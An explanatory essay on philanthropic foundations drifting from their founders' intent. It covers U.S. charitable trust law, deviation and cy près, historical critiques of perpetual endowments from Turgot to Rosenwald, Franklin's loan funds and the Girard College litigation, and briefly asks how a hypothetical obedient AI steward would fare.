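# Philanthropic foundations that drifted from their founders' intent, and whether AI stewards should prevent it

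## What donor intent is and who can enforce it

A philanthropic foundation holds private wealth for public purposes. Most founders expect their foundations to outlive them, so later trustees have to apply instructions given in another time. A small American case shows the difficulty. In 1899 Panthea Hopkins left her homestead to her church "to be used for and occupied as a parsonage", or pastor's house. According to Magallanes, in *Beyond Donor Intent*, the church later preferred to pay its pastor a housing allowance, and it asked a court for permission to sell the house and put the proceeds into its general account. A sale would depart from Hopkins's words but could still serve her aim if the money went on housing. The court allowed the sale but made the church hold the proceeds in a separate trust for the pastor's housing.

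Donor intent is what a donor wanted a gift or foundation to do, as shown by the founding documents and other evidence. A foundation drifts when its spending or practice moves away from that intent without the donor's consent. If the church had sold the house and spent the money on a new roof, it would have drifted. The dead hand is a dead person's control over property through the instructions they left. Hopkins still controlled the money this way after the house was gone.

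A foundation can drift far from its founder's views without breaking any legal rule, and how far depends first on its legal form.

### The two legal forms

Almost every American foundation is either a charitable trust or a nonprofit corporation. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property for a charitable purpose under terms that the donor sets and a court supervises. A nonprofit corporation owns its property outright, and a board of directors governs it under a charter (the articles or certificate of incorporation) and bylaws.

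*Donor Intent* (Mayer 2003), a guide for donors and their lawyers, explains that trustees who want to depart from the terms of a trust must generally petition a court, and usually have to persuade the state attorney general as well as the judge. In most states, the directors of a corporation can rewrite its purposes by majority vote. When Mayer wrote, New York was the only state that required a court to approve such an amendment. A founder can put a ban on amendments into the charter, but Mayer warns that an overreaching board might delete the ban first and then the purposes. Officials would be unlikely to stop it, because state offices check that the paperwork is in order and the federal tax authority checks that the foundation still qualifies for its exemption. The tax authority audited 350 of the 56,658 returns that private foundations filed in 1998.

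The breadth of the founder's wording matters as much as the legal form. A founder can set up either a trust or a corporation to support one school or to support charity in general. If a corporation's charter gives its purpose only as the public welfare, the directors can switch from funding hospitals to funding opera without amending it. The Ford Foundation had a charter this broad. Trustees of a narrow trust must go to court for every change of purpose.

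However, courts apply trust rules to restricted gifts even when the recipient is a corporation, as Brody (2004) explains in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*. A university that accepts money for a chair of Greek, for example, cannot remove that restriction by changing its charter. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, aimed in its recent restatement of charity law, *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, to set the same rules for charities of every legal form as far as possible. The choice of form therefore matters most when a founder gave money for a corporation's general purposes and relied on the charter to protect the rest of their intent.

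### Why charitable trusts may last for ever

The rule against perpetuities traditionally limited private trusts to roughly the lifetimes of people already living plus 21 years, but charitable trusts are exempt. *Restricted Charitable Gifts to the Government* (Weisbord and de Borja, 2025) cites a restatement of the law that accepts a charitable trust meant to run "for an indefinite or an unlimited period". The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute of 2000, has been enacted in some version by many states. By contrast, the text of the code that the Kansas Judicial Council printed with the drafters' comments allows only 21 years of enforcement for a trust that has no identifiable beneficiary and whose purpose is neither charitable nor the care of an animal.

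The exemption depends on public benefit. The Code's list of charitable purposes, which descends from an English statute of 1601, covers the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, government and anything else "beneficial to the community". Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* shows that this last category has grown to include protecting the environment, which would not have counted as charity in 1601.

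Abbinante, in *Protecting "Donor Intent" in Charitable Foundations*, describes a bargain in which the donor gives up a fortune for the public good and receives favourable tax treatment and a permanent say in how trustees use the money. Abbinante and Brody justify the permanent say as a way to encourage giving, since a donor who expects trustees to ignore instructions may keep the money in the family. Abbinante presents this only as a possibility, and the size of the effect is an open question. Weisbord and de Borja accept the bargain as settled law but cite reasons to doubt that obeying donors always serves society: donors have imperfect information, their restrictions can harm other people, and one generation's choices may be unfair to the next.

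The donor and beneficiaries of a private trust can agree to change or end it. A perpetual charitable trust lacks this option because it benefits a section of the public, which cannot consent as a group, so changing or ending it requires a judge's approval.

### Deviation and cy près

Judges have two main powers for changing a charitable trust. Deviation lets them change how trustees administer the trust while keeping its purpose. Cy près (law French, from a phrase meaning "as near as possible") lets them replace a failed charitable purpose with one close to it.

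The trustees normally petition for deviation. Under the Uniform Trust Code, they must show that circumstances have arisen that the donor did not anticipate, and that a change would further the trust's purposes. The judge then makes the change, as far as practicable, in line with the donor's "probable intention". The Code also lets a court alter purely administrative terms without proof of unanticipated circumstances if keeping them would be impracticable or wasteful, or would impair the running of the trust.

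Cy près has stricter requirements. Trustees, the attorney general or a person with a special interest in the charity may petition for it, and the Code also allows the donor to do so. According to Magallanes, the petitioner traditionally had to prove that the purpose had become impossible or impracticable, that it was genuinely charitable, and that the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning a wish to benefit charity even if the chosen scheme failed. Without proof of general intent, the trust failed and the property went back to the donor or, more often, to the donor's estate. Heirs therefore had a reason to argue that the donor had cared only about the chosen scheme.

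The Code presumes general intent and widens the grounds for court action. A court may modify the trust, or end it and give the property to other charities, when a purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The result must be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes.

An invented bequest illustrates the two doctrines. Edith Marlow dies in 1930 and leaves $300,000 in trust to treat tuberculosis patients from Linden at the county sanatorium. Her will allows the trustees to hold only railway bonds. Decades later the bonds pay very little, and the trustees ask to invest more widely. This is a case for deviation, because Marlow did not foresee the decline of the railways, and the change would preserve her purpose and pay for more patients.

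Tuberculosis then becomes rare in Linden, and the trustees petition for cy près. Which ground they plead depends on the facts:

- If the will admits white patients only, the restriction is unlawful.
- If there is no tuberculosis left to treat, the purpose is impossible to achieve.
- If one patient turns up every ten years while the trust pays accountants every year, the purpose is impracticable.
- If the fund has grown to $20 million and the town's few cases cost $10,000 a year, applying all of it to them is wasteful.

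Trustees have no ground for changing a trust's purpose merely because they believe the money would save more lives in another country. Brody quotes the comment in the trust restatement that a purpose is not "wasteful" merely because a better use for the money exists. The term usually means that the trust has far more money than its purpose can use.

Suppose the court agrees that the purpose has failed. Care for other lung diseases in Linden is plainly closer to Marlow's purpose than a town library would be. Tuberculosis treatment in the next county is harder to rank because it depends on whether she cared more about the disease or the town. The two doctrines can also be hard to tell apart. When the sanatorium closes, a judge who regards it as one place among many to treat patients will use deviation, while a judge who thinks Marlow meant to support that institution will use cy près. Brody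 notes that courts have admitted the difficulty, and the Code adds to it by allowing deviation from terms about who receives the money. The choice of doctrine can decide a case because deviation, which allowed the Barnes Foundation's art gallery to move, is easier to obtain.

States also differ on what happens if the donor named a substitute. The model Code generally overrides a clause that would send the property to a non-charitable recipient, such as a nephew's family, once 21 years have passed since the trust began. Maine's *Cy pres* statute has the same four grounds but sets the limit at 50 years. Hawaii provided in 2021 that cy près does not apply if the document expressly names an alternative, and Kansas's drafting committee preferred the state's older statute to the Code's section.

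Judges do not grant these petitions freely. In 1975 Beryl Buck left oil-company stock worth about $10 million for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States. Brody reports that the stock was worth $400 million ten years later. A trustee asked to spend part of the income across the wider San Francisco Bay area, and the attorney general objected. The court refused the request in 1986, finding that the trustees could spend all the income effectively inside the county and that Buck's geographic limit was unequivocal. Brody finds that courts are most willing to remove racial restrictions, often willing to relax restrictions based on religion or sex, and least willing to relax geographic ones.

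### Who can enforce the terms

A founder's instructions have little force unless somebody can take the trustees to court for ignoring them. The legal right to bring a particular dispute before a court is called standing, and very few people have it in charity cases. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, part of an open legal casebook, says that under the general American rule, the beneficiaries of a charitable trust cannot sue to make the trustees do their duty, and neither can the donor unless the trust provides for it. The state attorney general or another official enforces the terms on the public's behalf. A student at an endowed school, a visitor to an endowed museum or a founder's grandchild therefore usually cannot sue.

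As Brody puts it, a gift no longer belongs to the donor once it is made, and its true beneficiaries are a group of people nobody can list. Because they cannot speak for themselves, an official represents them.

The exceptions include trustees, who can sue fellow trustees, and people whom the trust entitles to more than the public at large receives. Heirs may also appear in court where the failure of a trust would return the property to them, which is one reason the Uniform Trust Code's presumption of general charitable intent matters. Donors have had mixed results in court. In 1997, Connecticut's highest court refused to let the Carl J. Herzog Foundation sue to enforce the terms of its gift to the University of Bridgeport. In 2001, a New York appeals court let the widow of a donor named Smithers sue a hospital on behalf of his estate. The Code departs from the older rule by giving donors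 standing to enforce their own charitable trusts. This helps founders who are still alive, but the worst disputes tend to come after they die.

Enforcement of a dead founder's terms depends mostly on the attorney general. Brody quotes a Delaware court's worry that such a system rests on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Mayer finds that attorneys general seldom sue, and that when they do, it is usually because a change will directly affect a significant part of the community, as with the sale of a charitable hospital. A grantmaking board that changes its priorities over twenty years rarely affects a community so directly. Where the law requires no notice, the attorney general may not hear of the change until long afterwards. Another problem is that attorneys general and courts, as Brody describes, try to keep charitable money local even where the donor set no geographic limit.

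### Three kinds of fidelity

Even a diligent attorney general has to decide what counts as obeying the donor. Fidelity to the letter means following the text, which for Marlow's trustees would mean investing in railway bonds and paying sanatorium bills for as long as either existed. Outsiders can check whether trustees have followed the text, but trustees can follow it and still defeat its purpose. An Iowa donor named Lacy left money to make the Boy Scout troops of Oskaloosa outstanding compared with those of similar towns. The regional scout council took the money but set the troops' budget as if the fund did not exist, so the gift only replaced money the council would have spent anyway. The council argued that it had complied because the troops' budget was larger than the sum it received from the trust. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2002.

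The court was applying fidelity to the purpose, which means serving the aim behind the text. Deviation works on the same principle. The Code's drafters say it is meant to change "inopportune details" to carry out the donor's broader purposes. But a purpose can be stated more or less generally. Marlow's might be treating tuberculosis in Linden, curing the sick of Linden, or reducing disease. Each broader version gives the trustees more discretion, and almost any medical grant would qualify under the last.

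Fidelity to presumed present wishes means doing what the founder would want now. John Simon, a law professor, used a related idea, "posthumous surprise", to criticise the Buck decision. He argued that Buck would not have limited her gift to the county had she known it was worth $400 million rather than $10 million. Under traditional cy près, courts ask nearly the same question, but they imagine the donor at the date of the gift with better information. Present wishes are much harder to guess, because a founder who had lived on might also have changed her values.

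Evidence of what a donor would have wanted is often thin. In a Hawaiian case described by Magallanes, a donor named Lucas left land for a public park or educational centre, but the land proved unsuitable. The charity, with the family's agreement, wanted to sell its interest and build a centre elsewhere. The first court refused, but the appeal court approved the plan, relying heavily on testimony from Lucas's daughter about her mother's probable wishes. Brody urges scepticism about such claims, partly because heirs and charities have interests of their own. Magallanes proposes that once a purpose has failed, courts should instead ask what a reasonable donor would accept, weighing public benefit, the passage of time, the cost of running the new scheme and the risk of deterring future donors. That test would be easier to administer, but courts would no longer be trying to follow the particular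 founder's wishes.

### Four sources of drift

Some foundations drift because the founder's purpose was vague. Henry Ford is the standard example. Mayer reports that lawyers who searched the family and company papers did not find a single sentence from him about his philanthropy, so it is hard to say that later directors disobeyed him.

New trustees are another source of drift, because they bring their own views of what is worth funding. A foundation that lives on its investments has no customers or contributors to hold it to its original purpose. Brody points out that charity staff change frequently, so the people who negotiated a gift have often left by the time its terms cause trouble. Letting a like-minded organisation appoint the trustees only partly prevents drift, because that organisation may change too. Mayer's example is the YMCA in the United States, which began as an evangelical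 Christian body and became far more secular, so it would have been a poor guardian of an evangelical mission.

Lack of money can lead trustees to seek changes to a donor's terms that they would otherwise have followed. In 1949 the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave Fisk University, a historically black college in Nashville, part of the art collection of her late husband, Alfred Stieglitz, with conditions on its display and upkeep. By the early 2000s Fisk was in financial difficulty and could hardly meet those conditions, so it went to court to alter them.

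Cy près exists to deal with changed circumstances, such as when scientists cure the disease a charity was founded to fight, or an endowment outgrows its purpose. In 1822 the former president John Adams gave land to his home town of Quincy, Massachusetts, to fund a church and a school for the teaching of Greek and Latin. Weisbord and de Borja trace what followed. The town built the church, but the school opened only in 1870, closed in 1907 and never reopened. Courts later approved a girls' school as the substitute beneficiary and a fifty-year lease of the property to the local historical society. In 2007 the girls' school accused the city of investing the trust's money imprudently. The court eventually removed Quincy as trustee, and the city responded by trying to take the schoolhouse by compulsory purchase, which was still in litigation in 2025.

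## The case against perpetual endowments, from Turgot to Rosenwald

The Quincy trust was still in court two hundred years after John Adams made his gift. Critics of perpetual endowments expect such trouble. Since the eighteenth century, they have made four main claims: that founders cannot foresee what later generations will need, that trustees lose the founder's zeal, that the dead have no right to govern the living, and that money locked up in an endowment is wasted. These claims are independent of each other and call for different remedies. For example, a steward who never tired or disobeyed would make up for the trustees' lost zeal but would not improve the founder's foresight.

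### Turgot's attack on foundations

The French economist Turgot, who later ran Louis XVI's finances, made all four claims in 1757 in *Foundation*, an article for Denis Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. He defined founding as setting aside money to serve the founder's purpose forever. That purpose might be worship, public benefit or vanity, and he thought vanity was often the only real one.

Turgot first argued that even a founder with pure motives must predict every effect of the gift, including the harmful ones, and must tell the cause of a social evil from its symptoms. He doubted that even a genius could do this with the political science of his day. One of his examples was the asylum for repentant women, which admitted only women who could prove they had led a debauched life, and so did nothing about the reasons women fell into that life. He similarly argued that feeding people who do not work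 makes idleness more attractive, which reduces output and leaves more people poor. As evidence, he claimed that misery was most common in Spain and parts of Italy, where free relief was most abundant. This is weak evidence, since those places may have had so much relief because they were poor.

Turgot then argued that even a well-planned foundation decays, because founders cannot pass on their enthusiasm. A visitor who enters a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, while the attendants who work there every day hand out food and medicine without interest. Their guaranteed income gives them no reason to make an effort. Inspectors do not help, because they too grow idle or take a share of the profits, and someone would have to inspect them in turn. A tireless and obedient steward would answer this argument well, because an inspector who never grew idle or took bribes would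 not need another to inspect it.

Inflation ruined some foundations regardless of what their trustees did. Turgot estimated that a pound, once twelve ounces of silver, had fallen to less than a seventy-third of that weight. He also estimated that silver bought only a third of what it had before Europeans reached America. His figures imply that a fixed annuity set when the pound was still twelve ounces of silver had lost more than 99.5 per cent of its buying power. He wrote that a hospital with such a shrunken income would cut sickbeds and keep paying its chaplains.

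Turgot next argues that even without these failures, a well-funded foundation that keeps exactly to its purpose becomes useless when needs change. The wars in Palestine had produced countless foundations that served no purpose once the wars ended, and leper hospitals still covered Europe although leprosy had almost disappeared. Such institutions survive because some people profit from them, closing them takes long formalities, and the public is slow to notice that they are useless. A perfectly obedient steward would make this problem worse, because it would keep a leper hospital open indefinitely when negligent trustees might let it close.

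Turgot concluded that the government could redirect old foundations to new purposes or suppress them. He denied that "ignorant and short-sighted individuals" could bind generations not yet born. He held that citizens had rights society must respect, but that private bodies were society's own creations and ought not to outlast their usefulness. Making stewards more faithful would not answer this argument, because it does not depend on how well trustees behave. But *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* points out that public utility was his only test, and by that test the state would have no reason to touch an old foundation that was still doing good.

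Turgot also thought that foundations wasted wealth by taking land and capital out of circulation. New foundations piled up beside decayed ones because starting one was easier than reforming one. He compared foundations to tombstones. If everyone who had ever lived had one, the living would have to knock them down to find land to farm. A diligent steward might farm the land better but could not sell it if the founder had forbidden a sale.

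Turgot wanted people to meet ordinary needs such as food and schooling by their own efforts instead of through foundations, once the state had removed the obstacles. For local or temporary needs, such as an epidemic, he preferred town revenues or voluntary subscriptions. Subscribers can watch how the managers spend their money and stop paying if they object, and they stop giving once the need has passed.

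### Mill and Hobhouse on a time limit

John Stuart Mill agreed that the state could change old endowments, but he thought the public gained something by obeying founders for a while. In an 1833 essay on corporation and Church property, he argued that a founder's terms should bind only as far ahead as a prudent person could foresee. By the time he published *Endowments* in 1869, he regarded the state's right to intervene as settled. The law let owners tie up property for relatives for only one generation, so he saw no sense in calling it plunder to disobey a charitable founder after several centuries.

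Mill was now arguing against the opposite error. A Mr Fitch, who had investigated the abuses of endowments, wanted to ban gifts for public purposes unless they went through a body under public control. Mill replied that this would give a parliamentary majority a monopoly of education and charity.

Mill saw no reason to stop people leaving money to the public, since they may spend it on a school or a hospital while they are alive and the law lets them leave it to individuals when they die. He also argued that nobody can tell whether an unusual scheme works until someone has tried it, and that majorities rarely support schemes they find absurd. When one man left money for a hospital for sick animals, the public jeered, but Mill thought the hospital would be highly useful, partly because studying animal disease would help explain human disease.

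Because founders can foresee only so far ahead, Mill proposed that their control last for a fixed term, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, after which the state could change the purpose entirely. The new purpose would have to be permanent, so that governments could not raid endowments to cover a shortfall in a bad year. Before the term ended, the state could override the founder only to prevent a clear public harm. Mill's example was doles, indiscriminate handouts to the poor of a particular place, which he believed demoralised whole neighbourhoods. The state could spend that money on a school for children from the same group, but not on a better cause elsewhere.

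In Mill's view, a faithful steward would therefore be useful for two or three generations. Christ's Hospital, a school founded for both sexes, had 18 girls and 1,192 boys when he wrote, and an obedient steward would have protected the girls' share. After those first generations, a steward who still obeyed the founder would only obstruct the state.

Arthur Hobhouse, an English lawyer who had worked on the reform of endowed schools, was less patient with founders. In *The Dead Hand* (1880), a collection of addresses, he argued that property should always have a living owner who could manage it for present needs. In a passage that Heather Higgins, a foundation president, quotes in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, he supports this by saying that the law grants a vast power to "fortuitous and irresponsible hands", since anyone with money can set up a charity.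 He adds that if even the noblest founders' plans become unsuitable over time, the plans of an ordinary, complacent testator will do worse.

In a Victorian example from Higgins, trustees had to give the poor green clothes under the will of a Mr Greene and grey clothes under the will of a Mr Grey. Hobhouse was attacking the quality of founders' instructions, so a steward who carried them out perfectly would strengthen his case.

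### Rosenwald's twenty-five-year rule

Turgot, Mill and Hobhouse wanted the law to limit founders, but Julius Rosenwald limited himself voluntarily. Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up the Julius Rosenwald Fund in 1917. His grandson Peter Ascoli, in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, describes a board meeting on 30 April 1928 at which Rosenwald added Sears stock worth about $2 million, bringing the fund's assets to $20 million. He told the trustees to spend all of it, principal and interest, within 25 years of his death. He and Edwin Embree, whom he had hired to run the fund, also decided that no trustee except themselves could serve more than six consecutive years.

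Rosenwald defended the rule in a January 1929 *Saturday Evening Post* article, which JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929) quotes at length. He argued that storing up money for distant centuries implies a lack of confidence in later generations, who will be as humane and able as the present one and can meet their own needs. He also objected that it injects today's fortunes into the nation's affairs "five hundred or a thousand years hence". People know what is needed now and can reasonably guess what their children will need, so he thought a fortune should benefit those two generations and no more.

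Rosenwald's essay "The Principles of Public Giving", in the *Atlantic Monthly* of May 1929, gave more examples of obsolete charities. One was a fund that Bryan Mullanphy left to help travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. The railways made the fund useless, and according to Higgins, it took seven court cases over more than thirty years to change its purposes. Rosenwald proposed a modest remedy, which was for donors to let trustees spend up to 5 or 10 per cent of the capital each year, on top of the income, if they found a good use for it.

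Rosenwald published a second *Atlantic* essay, "The Trend Away from Perpetuities", in December 1930. He called perpetual trusts wasteful and "often actually harmful in their influence", and cited donors who had come to agree with him. Ascoli finds the essay self-serving and thinks it added nothing new.

Rosenwald shared Turgot's worry that zeal fades. He told his trustees that organisations that prolong their existence indefinitely almost always develop a "perfunctory attitude toward the work". But he also believed that donors who tie up their gifts insult the trustees they appoint. Some later admirers give more weight to his caution about trustees. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022) pairs him with John M. Olin, whose foundation also spent all its money and closed, and says both men knew that successor trustees might not carry out their wishes. In the *Atlantic* essays,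 though, Rosenwald mainly wanted to free living trustees from a dead donor's rules, so he would have opposed a steward bound to obey him for centuries.

His best-known gifts paid for schools for Black children in the segregated South. A reader's letter in American Heritage's *Imaginative Philanthropy* (1994) puts the total at five thousand schools in eleven states between 1912 and 1930. Rosenwald required local matching contributions, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*. He died in 1932, so the fund had until 1957 to spend its money, but it closed in 1948. The schools are good evidence for spending quickly on an urgent need, because children who needed classrooms in 1920 could not wait for an endowment to grow.

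Few donors followed his example, although George Eastman, Edward Filene and Robert Brookings loosened the terms of their gifts. In 1969 two members of Congress proposed limiting new foundations to 25 years after the donor's death, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. A study from the Capital Research Center (1998) recommended the same limit, but as a choice for donors rather than the state. Ascoli concludes that the campaign had little impact because most donors want to perpetuate their own names or their families'.

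### Franklin's loans to young craftsmen

Another of Rosenwald's examples was a pair of loan funds created by Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. According to Schwartz's *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* (2009), each city was to make small loans to married men under 25 who had completed apprenticeships and wanted to start their own businesses. Borrowers had ten years to repay at 5 per cent interest, which History News Network notes was below the market rate. Franklin had trained as a printer himself, and Schwartz quotes his belief that "good apprentices are most likely to make good citizens".

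In his will, Franklin planned two centuries ahead. He forecast that £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years, close to the actual result of about £131,500 at 5 per cent a year. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges, aqueducts and baths, and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He calculated that this would grow to £4,061,000, which the city and its state would divide.

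The forecast assumed that the cities could keep every pound out on loan. The will capped each loan at £60, so a city would have needed more than 2,180 qualified borrowers at once to lend out £131,000. Instead, the number of qualified borrowers fell. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships, and fewer of those who did opened their own shops. Higgins reports that the funds never approached the size Franklin had envisioned. By the time money became available for public works, the cities had already completed the grand projects he had in mind.

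Rosenwald wrote in 1929 that the class of people Franklin wanted to help no longer existed, though the scheme still had 61 years to run. In 1990 the Boston fund held nearly $5 million and the Philadelphia fund a little over $2 million, both short of the forecast. Under Mill's proposal, the state could have redirected both funds by 1890 at the latest.

City officials could not have saved the loans by searching harder for borrowers, because they could not create apprentices. A steward who followed Franklin's terms exactly would have turned away a 30-year-old electrician and an unmarried carpenter and left the money idle, which would also have defeated Franklin's plan for the fund to grow. A steward guided by his purpose might have lent to both, but would have needed permission to depart from the terms, such as a court can give through cy près, and would have had to decide whether Franklin cared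 most about skilled trades, small businesses or good citizens.

### The defence of perpetuity

*Charitable Endowments* (1997), a law review article, finds that perpetual endowments have been controversial only sporadically in a thousand years of Anglo-American philanthropy. One defence of them is that later generations may not be as generous as Rosenwald expected, a doubt that A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, raised with him. If Lowell was right, a donor who spends everything now may leave a future need unfunded.

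The MacArthur Foundation argues that, unless markets do unusually well, a foundation that pays out much more in one crisis will have much less for the next. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. If it pays out 5 per cent a year, it can give $5 million a year for ever. If it pays out 10 per cent, it gives about $102 million in the first fourteen years instead of $70 million, but by then it has lost just over half its capital, and from the fifteenth year its annual grants fall below $5 million. The better choice depends on whether early grants do more good than late ones. They probably did for the children in Rosenwald's schools, but a fund for fighting epidemics might be right to hold money back.

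Some institutions also want an income that does not depend on this year's donors. *Charitable Endowments* describes a debate among AIDS charities in the 1990s. One worried that a recession would keep people away from its $500-a-ticket fundraisers, and another hoped an endowment would reassure wealthy donors that the charity was stable. Others thought major donors wanted to see their money being used, and one charity chose to build a $2 million reserve instead of an endowment.

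In a 1928 birthday message reported by JTA, Rosenwald himself accepted college endowments as long as trustees could spend some of the principal. Trollinger argues in a historical study that American universities have adopted, with little critical thought, a stricter rule of spending only the annual earnings.

Time limits also have problems. The introduction to *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* asks why the right lifespan should be twenty years and not thirty or seventy. If the aim is strict fidelity, the law could set the limit at zero and require donors to give everything away during their lifetimes. Michael Joyce, who argues against Higgins in the same volume, would rather resist drift through legal, cultural and political means than accept government limits.

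The best use of long-lived endowments may be to fund slow experiments. In *Just Giving* (2018), quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Warnings from donors on perpetual philanthropy*, the political theorist Rob Reich argues that foundations are defensible only when they pay for long-term social experimentation. Like Mill, he values experiments that need time, but he holds that the state must always be able to intervene in an endowment. His argument therefore supports long-lived endowments but not their founders' permanent control over them.

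Jeff Raikes, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, doubts that old foundations take the necessary risks. By the third or fourth generation, he warns, trustees may worry too much about the institution's reputation to back a project that could fail badly. A steward with no reputation to protect might back it, if the founder's instructions allowed the risk.

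## When founders were obeyed too exactly: Girard College, Macon's park and the Hershey trust

Most complaints about foundations concern trustees who ignored the founder. But at Girard College in Philadelphia, a park in Macon, Georgia, and the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, the complaint is that trustees or judges held to the founder's terms after many people had come to think them unjust or wasteful.

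### Girard College

Stephen Girard, a French-born merchant and banker, was one of the richest men in the United States when he died in Philadelphia in 1831. He left most of his fortune to the city in trust, chiefly to build and run a boarding school. His will, as the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted it, reserved the school for "poor white male orphans" aged six to ten, and let the trust's income determine how many it took. ExplorePAHistory's *Girard College Civil Rights Landmark* explains that Pennsylvania then defined orphans as fatherless children, so a boy whose mother was alive could attend.

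The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Girard College* describes a 39-page will in which Girard chose the school's architectural style, called for a ten-foot wall around the grounds and banned clergy from entering. His relatives went to court in 1836 to break the will. Their lawyer, Daniel Webster, argued that the ban on clergy was immoral, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the will in 1844.

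For about a century the scheme worked much as Girard had planned. The college educated fatherless boys, who would usually have had to leave school for low-paid work. It opened in 1848 with 95 pupils and had 1,724 in 1934. By the end of the 1950s enrolment had fallen by more than half, partly because social security and welfare payments helped single parents keep their children at home. Many Black families had meanwhile moved into the surrounding streets. The trustees were short of pupils, but the will forbade them to admit the poor, fatherless Black boys who lived just outside the wall.

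In 1891 Nathan Mossell, a Black physician, helped a boy named Frank Wilson apply, and the school refused him. Six Black boys applied in 1954, the year the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. At the time, the college was run by the Board of Directors of City Trusts, a public body that manages charitable gifts to Philadelphia. According to the National Archives' *Girard College*, the mayor and the president of the city council, who both sat on the board, urged the other members to admit the boys and let the courts decide later. The others refused, holding that Girard's will predated and overrode the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws.

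The Pennsylvania courts sided with the board, but in 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them. It held that the board was an agency of the state, so its refusal to admit boys because of their race was unconstitutional even though it was the trustee of a private person's money.

After this ruling, no trustee could honor both Girard's choice of the city as trustee and his restriction of the school to white boys. The Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts in Pennsylvania, kept the racial restriction. On its own initiative, it replaced the city's board with thirteen private citizens, whom it believed the Fourteenth Amendment did not bind. Judge McLaughlin (1968), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown*, cites one new trustee's testimony that they swore to manage the will "in accordance with the way it was written". But Girard had also written that the city should run the school. Neither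 human trustees nor an AI steward could have decided which term to keep by following the will to the letter.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 1958, and the school stayed white for another ten years. On 1 May 1965 the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, led by the lawyer Cecil Moore, began picketing. Protesters came daily for seven and a half months, according to the history on Girard College's website. In December the city and the state sued the trustees on behalf of seven Black applicants. Joseph Lord, a federal judge, first ruled for the applicants under a state law on public accommodations, but an appeals court reversed him. Lord then ruled for them under the Fourteenth Amendment.

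This time the appeals court agreed with Lord. McLaughlin wrote that the private trustees were no more independent of the state than the board had been, because state judges had chosen them to keep the racial limit in force. A concurring judge, Francis Van Dusen, found no reason for replacing Girard's chosen trustee except to exclude boys who were not white. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to review the decision in May 1968, and on 11 September four Black boys and two Asian American boys entered the school.

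The court's order removed the racial limit and left the rest of the will in force. The school kept its endowment, which had grown from $6 million to more than $90 million by 1959. McLaughlin thought it inconceivable that in a changed world Girard would not be "quietly happy" to see the school open to all, but he gave no particular evidence for this guess about what Girard would now want. Girard had owned a slave, Hannah, to whom he left a pension, and he had put the word "white" in his will. The guess did not affect the outcome, because the court based its decision on the state's role in choosing the trustees.

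Girls had to wait longer to enter Girard College. Pennsylvania added a ban on sex discrimination to its constitution in 1971. In 1982, two women's rights groups sued under it on behalf of Sharone Gray, a 12-year-old who wanted the school's free teaching, housing and clothing (Education Week, *Pennsylvania E.R.A Invoked in Challenge To School's 'Boys Only'*, 1982). The Orphans' Court ruled that the school must admit girls (Education Week, 1983). The first girls entered in 1984, and the class of 1993 was the first to include women.

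By then the trustees had already loosened other terms to find pupils. Enrolment fell into the 200s in the late 1970s, and they raised the upper age for admission to 14, took boys who had lost their mothers, and accepted "functional orphans", children with a living parent who could not look after them. Calling these children orphans stretched Girard's wording a long way, but it served his purpose of educating poor children who lacked a parent's support.

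### The fight over boarding

A later dispute at Girard College concerned a term that had held up better over time. In 2013 the Board of Directors of City Trusts, which was once again the trustee, asked the Orphans' Court for permission to suspend boarding and the high school. Judge Simpson sets out the board's reasons in *Estate of S. Girard, Trust for Girard College* (2016). The trust's coal business was losing about $3.3 million a year in 2007, and its office buildings earned less after the 2008 recession. Its investment fund fell from $333 million in 2007 to $197.5 million in 2011. The board was selling capital to pay running costs, which Girard had expressly forbidden.

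According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge rules that Girard College must remain a boarding school* (2014), the board said it was spending $42,500 on each pupil and warned that the money could run out within 25 years. It proposed to teach 425 day pupils in the first eight grades and to bring back boarding once the fund had recovered to $350 million, which it estimated would take at least ten years.

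The board argued that boarding was only a means to education, so the court could change it through deviation. The Orphans' Court disagreed and found that boarding was part of the gift itself. Girard had promised his pupils lodging and maintenance as well as lessons, and wanted them to stay until they were old enough for an apprenticeship. Apprenticeships had since disappeared, but the judge thought Girard's aim, to keep pupils until they could live on their own, had not changed.

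The court also refused to apply cy près, because the trust could still afford boarding. By June 2014 the fund had recovered to $262.2 million, and in 2013 the trust had taken in about $3.5 million more than it spent. Girard had also planned for lean years by tying the number of pupils to the income, so the proper response to a smaller income was to house fewer children. Earlier trustees had followed this rule, and enrolment went from about 1,700 in 1948, when coal royalties were high, to 285 in 1985 and 753 in 2007.

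Simpson's court upheld the decision in 2016. So far the trust's finances have supported the judges. The Board of Directors of City Trusts' *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives the whole estate a net position of $490.5 million in June 2024, after a year in which it spent $26.6 million on the college. (This figure includes property, so it is not comparable with the investment fund that had worried the board.)

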